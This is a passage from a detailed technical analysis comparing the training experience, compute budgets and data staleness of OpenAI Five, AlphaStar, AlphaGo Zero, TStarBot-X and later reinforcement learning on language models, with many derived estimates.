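That could mean OpenAI trained on only one team in each game, or that it trained on both and counted each team's play as a separate year. The June figures fit either explanation, since 900 is five times 180 although a game has ten heroes.

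Rerun's hardware is weak evidence for the second explanation. Rerun needed about 113,000 to 125,000 half-speed games running at once to supply its optimisers if each game provided one team's data, or half as many if each provided both teams' data (derived: 468,000 timesteps a second ÷ a sample reuse of 1.0 to 1.1 ÷ 3.75 timesteps a second per team). It had 51,200 CPUs, so each CPU would have run more than two games in the first case and just over one in the second. The evidence is weak because Berner and colleagues do not say how many games a CPU could run.

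The safest description of the total is therefore 45,000 years of Dota experienced by one team. If OpenAI counted the two teams separately, the total time on the game clock was between 22,500 and 25,000 years (derived from 45,000 ÷ 2 and 45,000 ÷ 1.8).

### Rerun's experience

OpenAI did not publish Rerun's game experience in years, but it can be calculated from the run's constant batch size. Over 56,000 iterations, Rerun's optimisers processed 1.76 × 10<sup>12</sup> timesteps (56,000 × 32 × 983,040). If each timestep was used once, that is about 7,400 game-years, or about 3,700 years on the game clock if both teams supplied data. If the run continued to 71,000 iterations, as its dates allow, the 7,400 figure rises to about 9,400.

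On the central estimate, Rerun had about a sixth of OpenAI Five's experience (derived: 7,400 years ÷ 45,000 years) but became the stronger player. It also had less experience than the agent that lost at The International, which had played about 10,000 years. Rerun's network was more than three times as large as that agent's, and its code included ten months of improvements, so years of play alone are a poor guide to an agent's skill.

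### The first AlphaStar's 200 years

In January 2019 DeepMind wrote that each agent in its first, 14-day league had experienced "up to 200 years of real-time StarCraft play". Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, put this at about 10 million ten-minute games, which matches the conversion above (derived: 200 × 52,600 = 10.5 million). He added that 200 years was the maximum for any agent in the league and that some had trained for less. Multiplying 200 by the number of agents would therefore overstate the league's total.

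Writers often attribute the 200-year figure to the wrong version of AlphaStar. *AI and Wargaming* (2020), for example, gives the January version's training figures, 14 days and 200 years of play, for the later version that ranked above 99.8% of players. The later version trained for 44 days, and its total doesn't include the earlier 200 years because the new league reused no agents from past experiments (DeepMind, 2019).

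### Deriving a figure for the final AlphaStar

Vinyals and colleagues do not give the final version's experience in years. They do report that each agent's learner processed about 50,000 steps a second and that the agents waited 370 milliseconds on average between observations. The rest is derived:

1. 50,000 steps a second for 44 days is 1.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> steps.
2. At 0.37 seconds a step, that is 7.0 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds of play, or about 2,200 years.
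3. The learner trained on all the play it received twice. If the 50,000 includes the repeats, each agent had about 1,100 years of distinct play.

The lower figure is more likely, because "processes" most naturally describes everything the learner trains on. Engineers at Tencent, who built a smaller StarCraft system modelled on AlphaStar, read it the same way. *TLeague* (2020), which describes their training software, lists AlphaStar's learner as receiving 25,000 steps a second and consuming 50,000. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the same rates per TPU core, 195 received and 390 consumed. Both papers come from one project and rely on DeepMind's published numbers, so they support this interpretation but add no new evidence.

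The number of simultaneous matches provides a separate check on these estimates. Each agent had 16,000 matches running at once, which at normal speed would have produced about 1,900 years of play in 44 days (derived: 16,000 × 44 ÷ 365). The lower estimate implies that matches ran at 58% of normal speed, and the higher one implies 116%. DeepMind did not publish the speed, so both are possible, although 58% is close to the half speed that OpenAI chose for Dota.

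The estimates also rely on an average wait of 370 milliseconds, or 2.7 steps per second of play, but agents may have acted more or less often during training. *TLeague* gives only an upper limit of 4.4 steps per second, at which the lower estimate would fall to about 680 years (derived: 25,000 ÷ 4.4 × 44 ÷ 365).

Based on the best estimate of 1,100 years, each final agent had more than five times the experience of the most experienced agent in January. AlphaStar Mid, at 27 days, had about 680 years per agent, calculated as 1,115 × 27 ÷ 44.

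Only the three main agents accumulated their totals in one uninterrupted training run. Exploiters periodically restarted from the imitation network, so an exploiter's 1,100 years is the sum of many shorter runs.

### The human games

AlphaStar also learned from 971,000 recorded human games, while OpenAI Five used none. According to *AlphaStar Unplugged*, the average two-player game lasts about 11 minutes and provides two examples to imitate, one for each side. If AlphaStar's games were of similar length, they would contain about 20 years of play, or 41 if both sides count (derived: 971,000 × 11 minutes, and × 2). The 16,000 games that DeepMind used for refinement would add up to about four months.

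The human games amount to about 2% of one agent's later experience, or 4% counting both sides (derived from 20 ÷ 1,115 and 41 ÷ 1,115). These percentages understate the role of the human games, because human data also guided the later training.

### The two systems side by side

All the figures below are derived except OpenAI Five's 45,000 years. The low end of each AlphaStar range applies if the learner's rate includes repeats, and the high end applies if it does not.

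| | OpenAI Five | Rerun | AlphaStar, one agent | AlphaStar, all 12 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-years | 45,000 | 7,400 | 1,100–2,200 | 13,400–26,800 |
| Decisions | 1.06 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.95–1.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1.1–2.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Games | 530 million | 87 million | 59–117 million | 700 million–1.4 billion |

OpenAI Five had 20 to 40 times as many years of game experience as one AlphaStar agent. It made 56 to 112 times as many decisions, because it also acted more often, but it played only about 5 to 9 times as many games, because StarCraft games are shorter. The AlphaStar league as a whole played more games than OpenAI Five.

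Each AlphaStar network learned only from its own games, so the single-agent figure measures how much play one network needed. But the main agents would not have faced the same opponents without the other agents' training, so producing them took the experience of all 12 agents in the league.

### Comparison with a professional player

A person who played eight hours a day for ten years would accumulate about 3.3 years of game time (10 × 8 ÷ 24). OpenAI Five had about 13,500 times as much, and a final AlphaStar agent had about 330 to 670 times as much. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), a thesis on StarCraft II, puts the experience such systems usually need at "hundreds or thousands of years", which is right for AlphaStar but too low for OpenAI Five.

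These ratios leave out most of what a person knows before the first game. A new player can already read the description of a spell, recognise a wall and guess that a badly wounded enemy will run away. In OpenAI Five's first games, OpenAI saw the heroes walk aimlessly around the map. The system spent some of its 45,000 years of play learning things that people already know when they start Dota.

People also learn from one another. OpenAI Five repeatedly gave up its own safer side of the map to control the enemy's. Blitz, a professional commentator, told OpenAI he had learned this tactic only after eight years of play, when the professional team Team Liquid explained it to him. His hours of play don't include the games other people played to discover the tactic. OpenAI Five had to discover it through self-play, whereas AlphaStar could learn some of what other players had worked out from the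 human games it trained on.

Another difference is that a person can apply the lessons of one game in the next, while most of OpenAI Five's games ran in parallel. Each published version of its parameters corresponds to about 75 days of play (derived: 45,000 × 365 ÷ 220,000), collected in roughly a minute, so nothing learned from one game in that minute could be applied in the others. OpenAI accepted the need for extra data to shorten the training, and it preferred fresh data to reusing old data. The 45,000-year total therefore reflects a decision to save time as well as how slowly the algorithm learns, and a network could have learned to play at this level from less experience.

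None of these qualifications comes close to accounting for a gap of several thousand times. After the OG match, OpenAI acknowledged that its methods needed "massive amounts of experience", which could be impractical outside a game or simulation. It named reducing that amount as a next challenge. It thought the limitation might be less serious than it sounded, because it had used the same training system to teach a robotic hand to turn a block entirely in simulation, and the skill had transferred to a physical robot.

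## Why each piece of experience was used only once or twice

OpenAI Five needed tens of thousands of years of play partly because it trained on most of that play only about once. Its learning algorithm, PPO, works best on games that the current network has just played. OpenAI found that delaying the data by a few minutes, or training on it two or three times, slowed learning considerably. DeepMind trained AlphaStar on its data twice and corrected for the data's age.

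### Why old games are a poor guide

A policy gradient estimates how a small change to the current network would affect its results in the games it would play. Recorded games can replace those games only while the network has barely changed since it played them. If the network now attacks in 40% of fights but attacked in only 10% in the recorded games, the records contain too few attacks. The recorded results also come from attacks that the hero's teammates supported badly and the opponents defended against badly.

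Weighting each action by *r*, its current probability divided by its old one, makes up for the missing attacks but does not change how the recorded ones turned out. The ratio can also move far from 1 when training repeats on the same data. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* reports a test on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that random play gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Making several passes over the same data scored −0.39 with no limit on the ratio and 0.82 with the ratio clipped at ε = 0.2. PPO was designed to allow this reuse, and on small tasks it did.

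Berner and colleagues tracked the freshness of their data with two numbers, staleness and sample reuse. If version *N* of the network played a piece of a game and the optimisers are now training version *M*, the piece's staleness is *M* − *N*, where versions are 32 updates apart. Sample reuse is the rate at which optimisers consume data divided by the rate at which rollout workers produce it, so a reuse of 2 means the optimisers train on each sample twice on average.

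### From the game to the optimiser

In Rerun, a new version appeared about every 67 seconds (derived: 32 updates × 2.1 seconds). A segment of play went through three stages:

1. A rollout worker played 256 timesteps, which took about 68 seconds of real time at half speed.
2. The worker sent the segment to the optimisers, which treated it as 16 samples of 16 timesteps. Each optimiser had a buffer that held 4,096 samples.
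3. For each update, the optimiser drew 120 samples from its buffer at random. If new samples arrived at the same rate and pushed out the oldest, each one stayed for about 34 updates, or 72 seconds (derived: 4,096 ÷ 120, and × 2.1).

On average, a timestep waited 34 seconds for its segment to finish and 36 seconds in the buffer (derived as half of 68 and half of 72). *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), a study of language-model training, calls these two waits generation staleness and waiting staleness. The waits total about 70 seconds, or roughly one version. OpenAI aimed for a staleness between 0 and 1, and its estimate of one to two minutes for the whole loop suggests the average was near the top of that range or slightly above it.

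Earlier in the project, workers sent data only when a game ended. At Rerun's pace, the opening of a two-hour game would have been about 3,400 updates old by the time it was sent (derived from 7,200 seconds ÷ 2.1 seconds per update). Berner and colleagues found that gradients from such old data were "often useless or destructive".

A reuse of 1 meant that the optimisers used each sample once on average. Because they drew samples at random, they would have missed about 37% of them and drawn about 26% at least twice (calculated from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1).

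### OpenAI's experiments

OpenAI tested staleness and reuse with the same week-long, small-scale setup as its batch-size experiment.

| What OpenAI changed | Staleness or reuse | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held finished segments in a queue before sending them | About 8 extra versions of staleness | Much slower training |
| Cut the number of rollout workers | Reuse of 2 to 3 | Up to twice as slow |
| Cut rollout workers to one-eighth | Reuse of about 6.3 | Levelled off below TrueSkill 75 |
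| Doubled the number of rollout workers | Reuse of 0.57 | Slightly better than all the other reuse runs after about 5,000 versions |
| Trained only on current data, using each sample at most once | Staleness of 0 | Similar progress per version, but nearly three times as long to reach TrueSkill 150 |

A delay of eight versions lasts only about nine minutes at Rerun's pace (derived from 8 × 67 seconds), but it spans 256 updates, and the network changes quickly early in training. Later in Rerun, OpenAI cut the learning rate to a tenth of its starting value, so each update changed the network less. The same delay would probably have done less harm then, although OpenAI did not test this.

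The reuse results look different when measured by the amount of play instead of the number of updates. With a reuse of 2, each update consumes half as much new play, so a run that needs twice as many updates needs the same amount of play as a run with a reuse of 1. With a reuse of 3, it needs two-thirds as much (derived: 2 ÷ 2 and 2 ÷ 3). The repeated passes saved at most a third of the play and doubled the optimisers' work.

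Higher reuse would also have cost more money. The rollout workers and the GPUs that chose their actions took about 60% of OpenAI's spending. Halving both would cut the daily cost to 70%, but training would take twice as long, bringing the total to 140%. With a third as many machines and the same doubled training time, the total would be 120%. Both totals are derived and assume that other daily costs stayed the same. Doubling the machines would raise the daily cost to 160% for a small gain in speed. A reuse of about 1 was therefore sensible at those prices. More reuse could be the better choice if new experience were much more expensive, as it is with physical robots.

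The run with a reuse of 6.3 did much worse, finishing below the hand-written bot's TrueSkill of about 105. But this run also had one-eighth as many workers, and so one-eighth as many games running at a time, which made its data less varied. The data was also older, because samples stay longer in a buffer that fills slowly. A sample would have stayed for about 215 updates, or nearly seven versions (derived: 4,096 ÷ (120 ÷ 6.3), and ÷ 32). OpenAI's staleness experiment suggests that this delay alone would have slowed training.

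The synchronous run made about the same progress per version as the normal system, so staleness of around one version did almost no harm. The synchronous run was slower in real time because machines had to wait for one another.

All these experiments covered early training, and OpenAI ran most of the settings only once. The identical baseline runs varied so little that chance can't explain the failure at a reuse of 6.3, but the small benefit of doubling the workers is less certain.

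Berner and colleagues concluded that in early training "high quality data matters even more than compute consumed". Data quality and compute are hard to separate, because producing fresh data also takes compute. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that OpenAI would have gained little by moving money from playing games to training on them. Berner and colleagues also acknowledged that the results showed their method was sample-inefficient, since it could not usefully train on the same experience for more than a couple of gradient steps.

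OpenAI Five sometimes missed the target these experiments supported, because the relative speeds of its machines changed. When its sample reuse peaked at 2.7, about two-thirds of the samples the optimisers drew would have been repeats, under the same Poisson model. Processing those repeats probably taught the network little, but OpenAI's compute total includes all of that work.

### How AlphaStar corrected for old data

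AlphaStar's actors fetched new parameters every 10 seconds, by which time they were about 15 updates behind the learner (derived from 1.5 updates a second, assuming 64 steps per sequence). That is about half the number of updates between OpenAI Five versions. It doesn't include the delay while data was being generated or waiting in the learner's buffer.

Vinyals and colleagues corrected for the lag with V-trace, which *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced for training with many machines. V-trace starts from the same ratio as PPO, called the importance ratio, and usually caps it at 1. If an actor chose an action with 20% probability and the current network would choose it with 5%, the learner gives that action a quarter of the usual weight. If the current network would choose it with 40%, the ratio is 2, but the cap reduces it to 1.

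V-trace also multiplies the ratios along a sequence to decide how much a later prediction error should change the estimate for an earlier step. Without the cap, the product could become very large, as when twenty ratios of 1.2 multiply to about 38 (derived: 1.2<sup>20</sup>). The cap prevents this but adds some bias, because the learner estimates the results of a network somewhere between the old one and the current one.

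Espeholt and colleagues tested the correction, V-trace, on five tasks in a 3D environment, including mazes and laser tag. In some runs they drew half of each batch from a buffer of older play. This older data improved the final score on all five tasks with V-trace and lowered it on all five without correction. In laser tag, the score rose from 31.3 to 34.5 with V-trace and fell from 5.0 to 2.8 without it. The gains were modest, but they show that training on older data need not be harmful.

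The correction was harder to use in StarCraft II. Many different orders have the same effect, so the current network may give a recorded order a low probability even though it would behave in much the same way. The product of the ratios then shrinks towards zero after a few steps, and the learner ignores useful information. Vinyals and colleagues therefore used V-trace to update the choice of actions but left the estimates of future reward uncorrected. In a simplified test against fixed opponents, V-trace alone won 49% of games. Adding the uncorrected reward estimates raised this to 73%, and adding UPGO, which learns from stretches of play that went better than expected, raised it to 82%. Vinyals and colleagues did not publish a comparison of using the data once and twice, so the benefit of AlphaStar's replay is unknown.

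### Later results on stale and reused data

Berner and colleagues suggested that methods better suited to old data might improve a system like theirs. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman at OpenAI found one such method in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021). PPO uses the old network both to correct for the age of the data and to limit how fast the current network changes. Hilton and colleagues used the network that had played the games for the correction and a more recent one for the limit. They then artificially delayed the data in 16 simple video games.

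Ordinary PPO got worse with even a short delay, while the modified version lost little performance until the data was about eight iterations old, or 524,288 steps (derived: 8 × 65,536). Some of the slowdown in Dota may therefore have come from how PPO limits updates rather than from the old data itself. The match between eight iterations here and eight versions in OpenAI's small Dota runs is a coincidence, since eight versions in those runs covered about 31 million timesteps (derived: 8 × 32 × 122,880).

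Most research on language models since 2025 has found that a short lag is harmless and that longer ones need correction. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) let training run up to four or eight updates ahead of the machines generating responses, and both limits worked equally well. Eight updates is only a quarter of an OpenAI version, so this does not contradict the Dota results. Khatri and colleagues also found that continuous asynchronous training was more efficient than alternating between generation and training, because machines spent less time idle.

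*COPC* (2026) reports good results at a lag of 64 steps, which is two OpenAI versions if each step is one update. Its method corrects both the action probabilities and the advantages, which also go out of date, and it trained 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO. On a search task, most of the other asynchronous methods compared collapsed late in training. OpenAI's one-week experiments could have missed a failure that takes longer to appear.

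Evidence from language models is more favourable to reuse than OpenAI's Dota results. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most reinforcement learning on language models still takes a few gradient steps on each set of responses and then discards them. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, instead kept responses up to a certain age, favoured those with large advantages, and added the reused responses to a full batch of fresh ones. Their method beat both ordinary training and simple replay at three model sizes. OpenAI's optimisers drew repeats at random and used them in place of fresh data, so the Dota experiments do not rule out a benefit from more selective reuse.

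Some reports of successful reuse are about repeating tasks rather than experience. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that moderate repetition did little harm, but it appears to have repeated the training problems. The model writes new answers each time, much as OpenAI Five played new games with the same heroes.

Old play can also be useful for imitation. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026), a fresh language model learned to imitate the archived responses from an earlier run, in their original order and with one update per batch. Its learning curve closely matched the first model's, even though it received no rewards. Imitation could therefore make it possible to repeat a run such as OpenAI Five's with less compute, but the first run would still have to discover the skills through fresh play.

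## How the budgets compare with earlier and later reinforcement learning

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, used roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days of compute, about twice OpenAI Five's 770. However, AlphaGo Zero spent nearly all of its compute on choosing moves, while OpenAI Five's figure excludes the compute it spent choosing actions. Counting only the compute used to update the networks, OpenAI Five used about a hundred times as much.

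The table compares OpenAI Five and AlphaStar with several other systems. DQN learned to play Atari games, and AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional Go player without a handicap. AlphaZero applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, shogi and Go. TStarBot-X is Tencent's StarCraft II system, which is smaller than AlphaStar.

| System | Year | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Updates × batch | Experience | What the compute figure counts |
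|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2013 | 0.000027 | 5 million × 32 examples | 160 million examples, including repeats (derived) | Training |
| AlphaGo, first version | 2015 | about 2 (derived) | 10,000 × 128 games in the reinforcement-learning stage | 1.3 million games in that stage (derived) | GPU time in all three training stages, at an assumed speed |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 2017 | about 1,700 (derived) | 3.1 million × 2,048 positions | 29 million games | Training and choosing moves |
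| AlphaZero, Go | 2017 | about 500 (derived) | 700,000 × 4,096 positions | 21 million games | Training and choosing moves |
| 1v1 Dota bot | 2017 | no printed figure | 20 a minute × 8.4 million observations | about 300 game-years a day | — |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | 770 | 7 million × 1–3 million timesteps | 45,000 game-years | Training |
| Rerun | 2019 | 150 | 1.8 million × 983,040 timesteps | 7,400 game-years (derived) | Training |
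| AlphaStar | 2019 | 700–3,500 (derived) | 5.8 million × 512 sequences for each agent (derived, assuming 64 steps each) | 1,100–2,200 game-years for each agent (derived) | Training and choosing actions, for all 12 agents |
| TStarBot-X | 2020 | 144 GPUs for 57 days | — | 20 billion steps (derived) | Hardware for training and choosing actions |

DQN and OpenAI Five made a similar number of updates, 5 million and 7 million, but OpenAI Five used 29 million times as much compute (derived: 770 ÷ 0.000027). Nearly all the growth was in the compute used for each update. The batch grew from 32 examples to more than a million timesteps, and the compute per example or timestep grew about 490-fold (derived: 7.4 × 10<sup>9</sup> ÷ 1.5 × 10<sup>7</sup>).

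### OpenAI's comparison with AlphaGo

Berner and colleagues reported that OpenAI Five used batches 50 to 150 times the size of AlphaGo's, a model 20 times the size and 25 times the training time. AlphaGo was trained in several stages, and the three ratios appear to be based on different stages.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe the stages in their paper on AlphaGo. Each used 50 GPUs:

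- For about three weeks, a policy network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from 28.4 million positions.
- For one day, the policy network played earlier versions of itself and learned from the results. This was the reinforcement-learning stage, with 10,000 batches of 128 games.
- For one week, a separate value network learned to predict the winner from more than 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

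At about 150 moves a game, 128 games contain about 19,200 positions. OpenAI Five's batches of one to three million timesteps are 52 to 156 times as large (derived), which matches the published range. The training-time ratio matches a comparison with the value network's week of training, since 180 days ÷ 7 days is about 26. The layer dimensions imply about 3.9 million weights in the policy network and 4.0 million in the value network. OpenAI Five's 158.5 million parameters are 20 times the combined total (derived).

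If this reconstruction is right, the batch ratio is based on the one-day stage and the time ratio on the one-week stage. OpenAI Five trained for 180 times as long as AlphaGo's reinforcement-learning stage, but only about 6 times as long as all three stages together (derived: 180 days ÷ 29 days).

These figures also describe the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that the version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 had larger networks and trained "over several months". OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, which may not have been much longer.

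The batch ratio also changes if batches are measured in complete games. A Dota game has about 20,000 timesteps, so OpenAI Five's batches contained the equivalent of 49 to 157 games (derived: 983,040 ÷ 20,000 and 3,145,728 ÷ 20,000). AlphaGo's batches contained 128 games, so most of the 50- to 150-fold difference in batch size comes from the length of the games. OpenAI Five's batches were more varied than the same number of complete games would be, because the optimisers drew two-second samples from many different games.

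AlphaGo's compute in the table is a rough estimate. It assumes that the GPUs were as fast as the Nvidia K40s in one of OpenAI's worked examples and ran at 33% of their peak (derived: 50 × 29 days × 0.0042 petaflop/s × 0.33 = 2.0). Han and colleagues, who built TStarBot-X, list 176 GPUs and 1,202 CPU cores for AlphaGo. AlphaGo used that hardware to play its matches, so it can't be compared with the training hardware they list for OpenAI Five and AlphaStar.

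### Was the scale unprecedented?

Berner and colleagues wrote that the key to Dota was scaling existing systems "to unprecedented levels, utilizing thousands of GPUs over multiple months". They acknowledged that other projects of the time, including AlphaStar, had matched or slightly exceeded their scale.

AlphaGo Zero had already used more than twice as much compute as OpenAI Five. OpenAI's *AI and compute*, published in May 2018, plots AlphaGo Zero on a chart but doesn't state its total. The chart's title gives a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, and the post puts AlexNet at 0.0054 to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, so AlphaGo Zero's total is between 1,620 and 1,740 petaflop/s-days (derived).

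The chart's estimates could be off by a factor of two or three, so AlphaGo Zero's total could be as low as 810 or 540 petaflop/s-days (derived). Based on the chart, AlphaGo Zero probably used more compute than OpenAI Five.

OpenAI Five also used far less compute than the trend in OpenAI's post, which reported that the compute in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, the largest run 18 months after AlphaGo Zero would have used about 67,000 petaflop/s-days (derived: 1,700 × 2<sup>18 ÷ 3.4</sup>), about 87 times as much as OpenAI Five.

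OpenAI Five's training compute was close to the norm for large projects, according to later data. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) reports training compute for 123 notable systems and fits a separate trend to the very large ones, starting with AlphaGo. That trend starts at 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in September 2015 and doubles every 9.9 months, so it reaches about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> in April 2019 (derived). OpenAI Five used 6.7 × 10<sup>22</sup>. By the same calculation, AlphaGo Zero used about six times the trend value for late 2017.

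Sevilla and colleagues chose the members of the large-scale group partly by judgement, so the close match for OpenAI Five may be luck. There is more support for treating AlphaGo Zero as an outlier. They cite Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

Earlier work had also used thousands of chips. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train its network. Training took only 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go, whereas OpenAI ran its machines for months. OpenAI wrote that after The International, the only way left to increase the scale was "training for longer".

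### Why search makes the counts hard to compare

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero chose their moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulations before each move. Each simulation follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network estimates who is winning there and which moves look best, and the program uses the result to update its statistics for the moves that led there. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move and generally favoured the moves visited most often. The network was then trained to predict the search's move probabilities and the winner of the game.

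Each move in training therefore required about 1,600 uses of the network, while OpenAI Five's network runs once per hero at each timestep. The cost of AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run can be estimated in three steps, all derived:

1. In 29 million games of about 150 moves, with 1,600 simulations a move, the network evaluated about 7.0 × 10<sup>12</sup> positions.
2. In 3.1 million updates of 2,048 positions, it trained on 6.3 × 10<sup>9</sup>. Training on a position takes about three times as much arithmetic as evaluating it, so this equals 1.9 × 10<sup>10</sup> evaluations.
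3. Choosing moves therefore took about 365 times as much arithmetic as training.

The network had 40 blocks of layers. If each block had two layers with 256 filters, one evaluation took about 3.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations. Choosing moves would then have taken about 2,750 petaflop/s-days and training about 7.5 (derived). OpenAI's chart implies about 1,700, which must include the search used to choose moves. The difference between that figure and the derived total is within the accuracy that OpenAI aimed for.

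The table's AlphaZero figure comes from the same calculation, with 800 simulations per move and a network half as deep. The paper's timings support the assumed game length. Each Go move took 200 milliseconds, so if each of the 5,000 TPUs played one game at a time for 34 hours, the 21 million games averaged about 146 moves (derived).

The choice of measure greatly affects how AlphaGo Zero compares with OpenAI Five. Except for the published batch sizes, run lengths and AlphaGo Zero's number of games, these figures are derived:

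| Measure | AlphaGo Zero | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five ÷ AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for training and choosing actions (petaflop/s-days) | 1,700 | 1,030 | 0.6 |
| Compute for training only (petaflop/s-days) | 7.5 | 770 | about 100 |
| Batch size (positions or timesteps) | 2,048 | 0.98–3.15 million | 480–1,536 |
| Length of training | 40 days | 180 days | 4.5 |
| Games played | 29 million | 530 million | 18 |
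| Positions or timesteps played | 4.4 billion | 10.6 trillion | about 2,400 |
| Positions or timesteps the network evaluated | 7.0 trillion | 10.6 trillion | 1.5 |

"Experience" is ambiguous for a program that searches, as the last two rows show. AlphaGo Zero played far fewer positions than OpenAI Five but examined nearly as many. The examined positions affected learning because they determined the search preferences that the network was trained to predict.

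Batch size shows the clearest difference of these measures, because both systems averaged a stated number of examples into each update. However, the earlier 1v1 Dota bot had a larger nominal batch than OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five's amounts of actual play and training arithmetic were unprecedented, but its total compute probably was not.

Search also changes how long data stays useful. AlphaGo Zero drew its batches from the latest 500,000 games, about 17 hours of play at its average pace (derived from 500,000 ÷ 29 million × 40 days), whereas OpenAI Five learned poorly from data that was only minutes old. AlphaGo Zero probably tolerated older data because its network learned to predict the winner and the moves recommended by the search, and a recommendation from several hours earlier was usually still better than the move the network would choose without search.

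Training compute also excludes the compute used for search during matches. In Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues' tournament, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds a move, and 3,055 when its network played the move it gave the highest probability, without search. OpenAI Five played without search, so its strength came entirely from its trained network.

The same method would have taken a great deal of computation in Dota. According to OpenAI, the game's code takes milliseconds to advance by one frame, while a chess or Go engine takes nanoseconds. If each simulation advanced the game by one four-frame timestep, at one millisecond per frame, 1,600 simulations would take 6.4 seconds (derived), whereas OpenAI Five makes a decision every 0.133 seconds. A search would also have had to estimate what the enemy was doing out of sight, which is unnecessary in Go.

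### StarCraft II on smaller budgets

TStarBot-X came closest to repeating AlphaStar with far less computing power. Han and colleagues trained it for 57 days, longer than AlphaStar's 44, but with much less hardware:

| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | TStarBot-X as a share of AlphaStar (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network parameters | 139 million | 20 million | 14% |
| Human games for imitation | 971,000 | 309,571 | 32% |
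| CPU cores | 50,400 | 13,440 | 27% |
| Simultaneous matches | 192,000 | 6,720 | 3.5% |
| New steps per second (derived) | 300,000 | 4,100 | 1.4% |
| Steps trained on per second (derived) | 600,000 | 20,000 | 3.4% |

TStarBot-X generated about 20 billion steps in total (derived from 4,128 steps per second for 57 days). If its steps were as long as AlphaStar's, that is about 240 years of game time. It trained on each step about five times (derived from 210 steps consumed and 43 generated per second per GPU), compared with twice for AlphaStar.

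Comparing CPU cores greatly understates the difference in size between AlphaStar and TStarBot-X. AlphaStar produced about 5.9 new steps a second for each core, and TStarBot-X produced about 0.3 (derived). TStarBot-X, which came from a smaller laboratory, also had only a quarter as many cores, so it produced about one-seventieth as many new steps per second in total.

TStarBot-X beat two Master players 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmaster players 7–0 and 4–1. However, it played only Zerg, trained on a single map and, unlike the final AlphaStar, had no camera limit. Han and colleagues could not enter it in Battle.net's ranking system, so they relied on a few dozen games against these four invited players. The results show that it could beat very strong players under narrower conditions, but not that it matched AlphaStar.

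Han and colleagues first tried to follow AlphaStar's method on their own hardware, with one main agent and four exploiters. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks and learned little else. The exploiters found too few strategies to force it to adapt.

They therefore added more human knowledge and changed the league:

- They divided the human games by strategy and trained a separate starting agent on each group, so that the exploiters began with different styles of play.
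- They wrote rules that guided the main agent in a few critical situations, such as which building it needs before it can produce a certain unit.
- They let some exploiters continue from earlier exploiters that could still be improved, instead of starting again.
- For the last 15 days, they limited how far each agent could move from its own version of about 12 hours earlier. The agents then improved noticeably faster.

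Han and colleagues conclude that a faithful copy of AlphaStar's method cannot succeed at their scale. But their test also used a smaller network and a different mix of exploiters, so it shows only that their reduced version failed, not how much more compute that version would have needed to succeed.

Much smaller projects have produced much weaker players. The thesis *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* describes StarCraft II agents that took several days to train on limited hardware and could compete with some of the game's built-in bots. Reinforcement learning improved on imitation in all three experiments, and an agent trained only against an easy Zerg bot did moderately well against a hard one. The agents played on one map and did not use self-play or a league.

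A small run went further in the simpler, one-against-one version of Dota. OpenAI trained a bot with 16 GPUs and 4,500 CPU cores, rewarding it only for winning. It learned about ten times more slowly than usual but reached a TrueSkill of 70, which OpenAI considered semi-professional. OpenAI's best 1v1 bot reached 90. The main 1v1 system had 256 GPUs, but it also used a different reward, so the gap in skill was not due to hardware alone.

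### Reinforcement learning on language models

The GRPO experiments on language models described earlier used batches of 512 to 8,192 responses. If a response averages 1,000 tokens, those batches contain about 0.5 to 8 million tokens (derived). OpenAI Five's batches of one to three million timesteps fall within that range. Responses can be much longer, which would increase the number of tokens in a batch but not the number of responses.

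OpenAI Five used little compute per timestep by the standards of language models. Rerun used 7.4 × 10<sup>9</sup> operations per timestep, about as many as it takes to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model on one token (derived: 7.4 × 10<sup>9</sup> ÷ 6). OpenAI Five's total of 770 petaflop/s-days would train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 1.4 trillion tokens, or a 100-billion-parameter model on about 110 billion (derived: 6.65 × 10<sup>22</sup> ÷ 6 ÷ the number of parameters). Like the 770 total, these figures exclude the compute used to generate the data.

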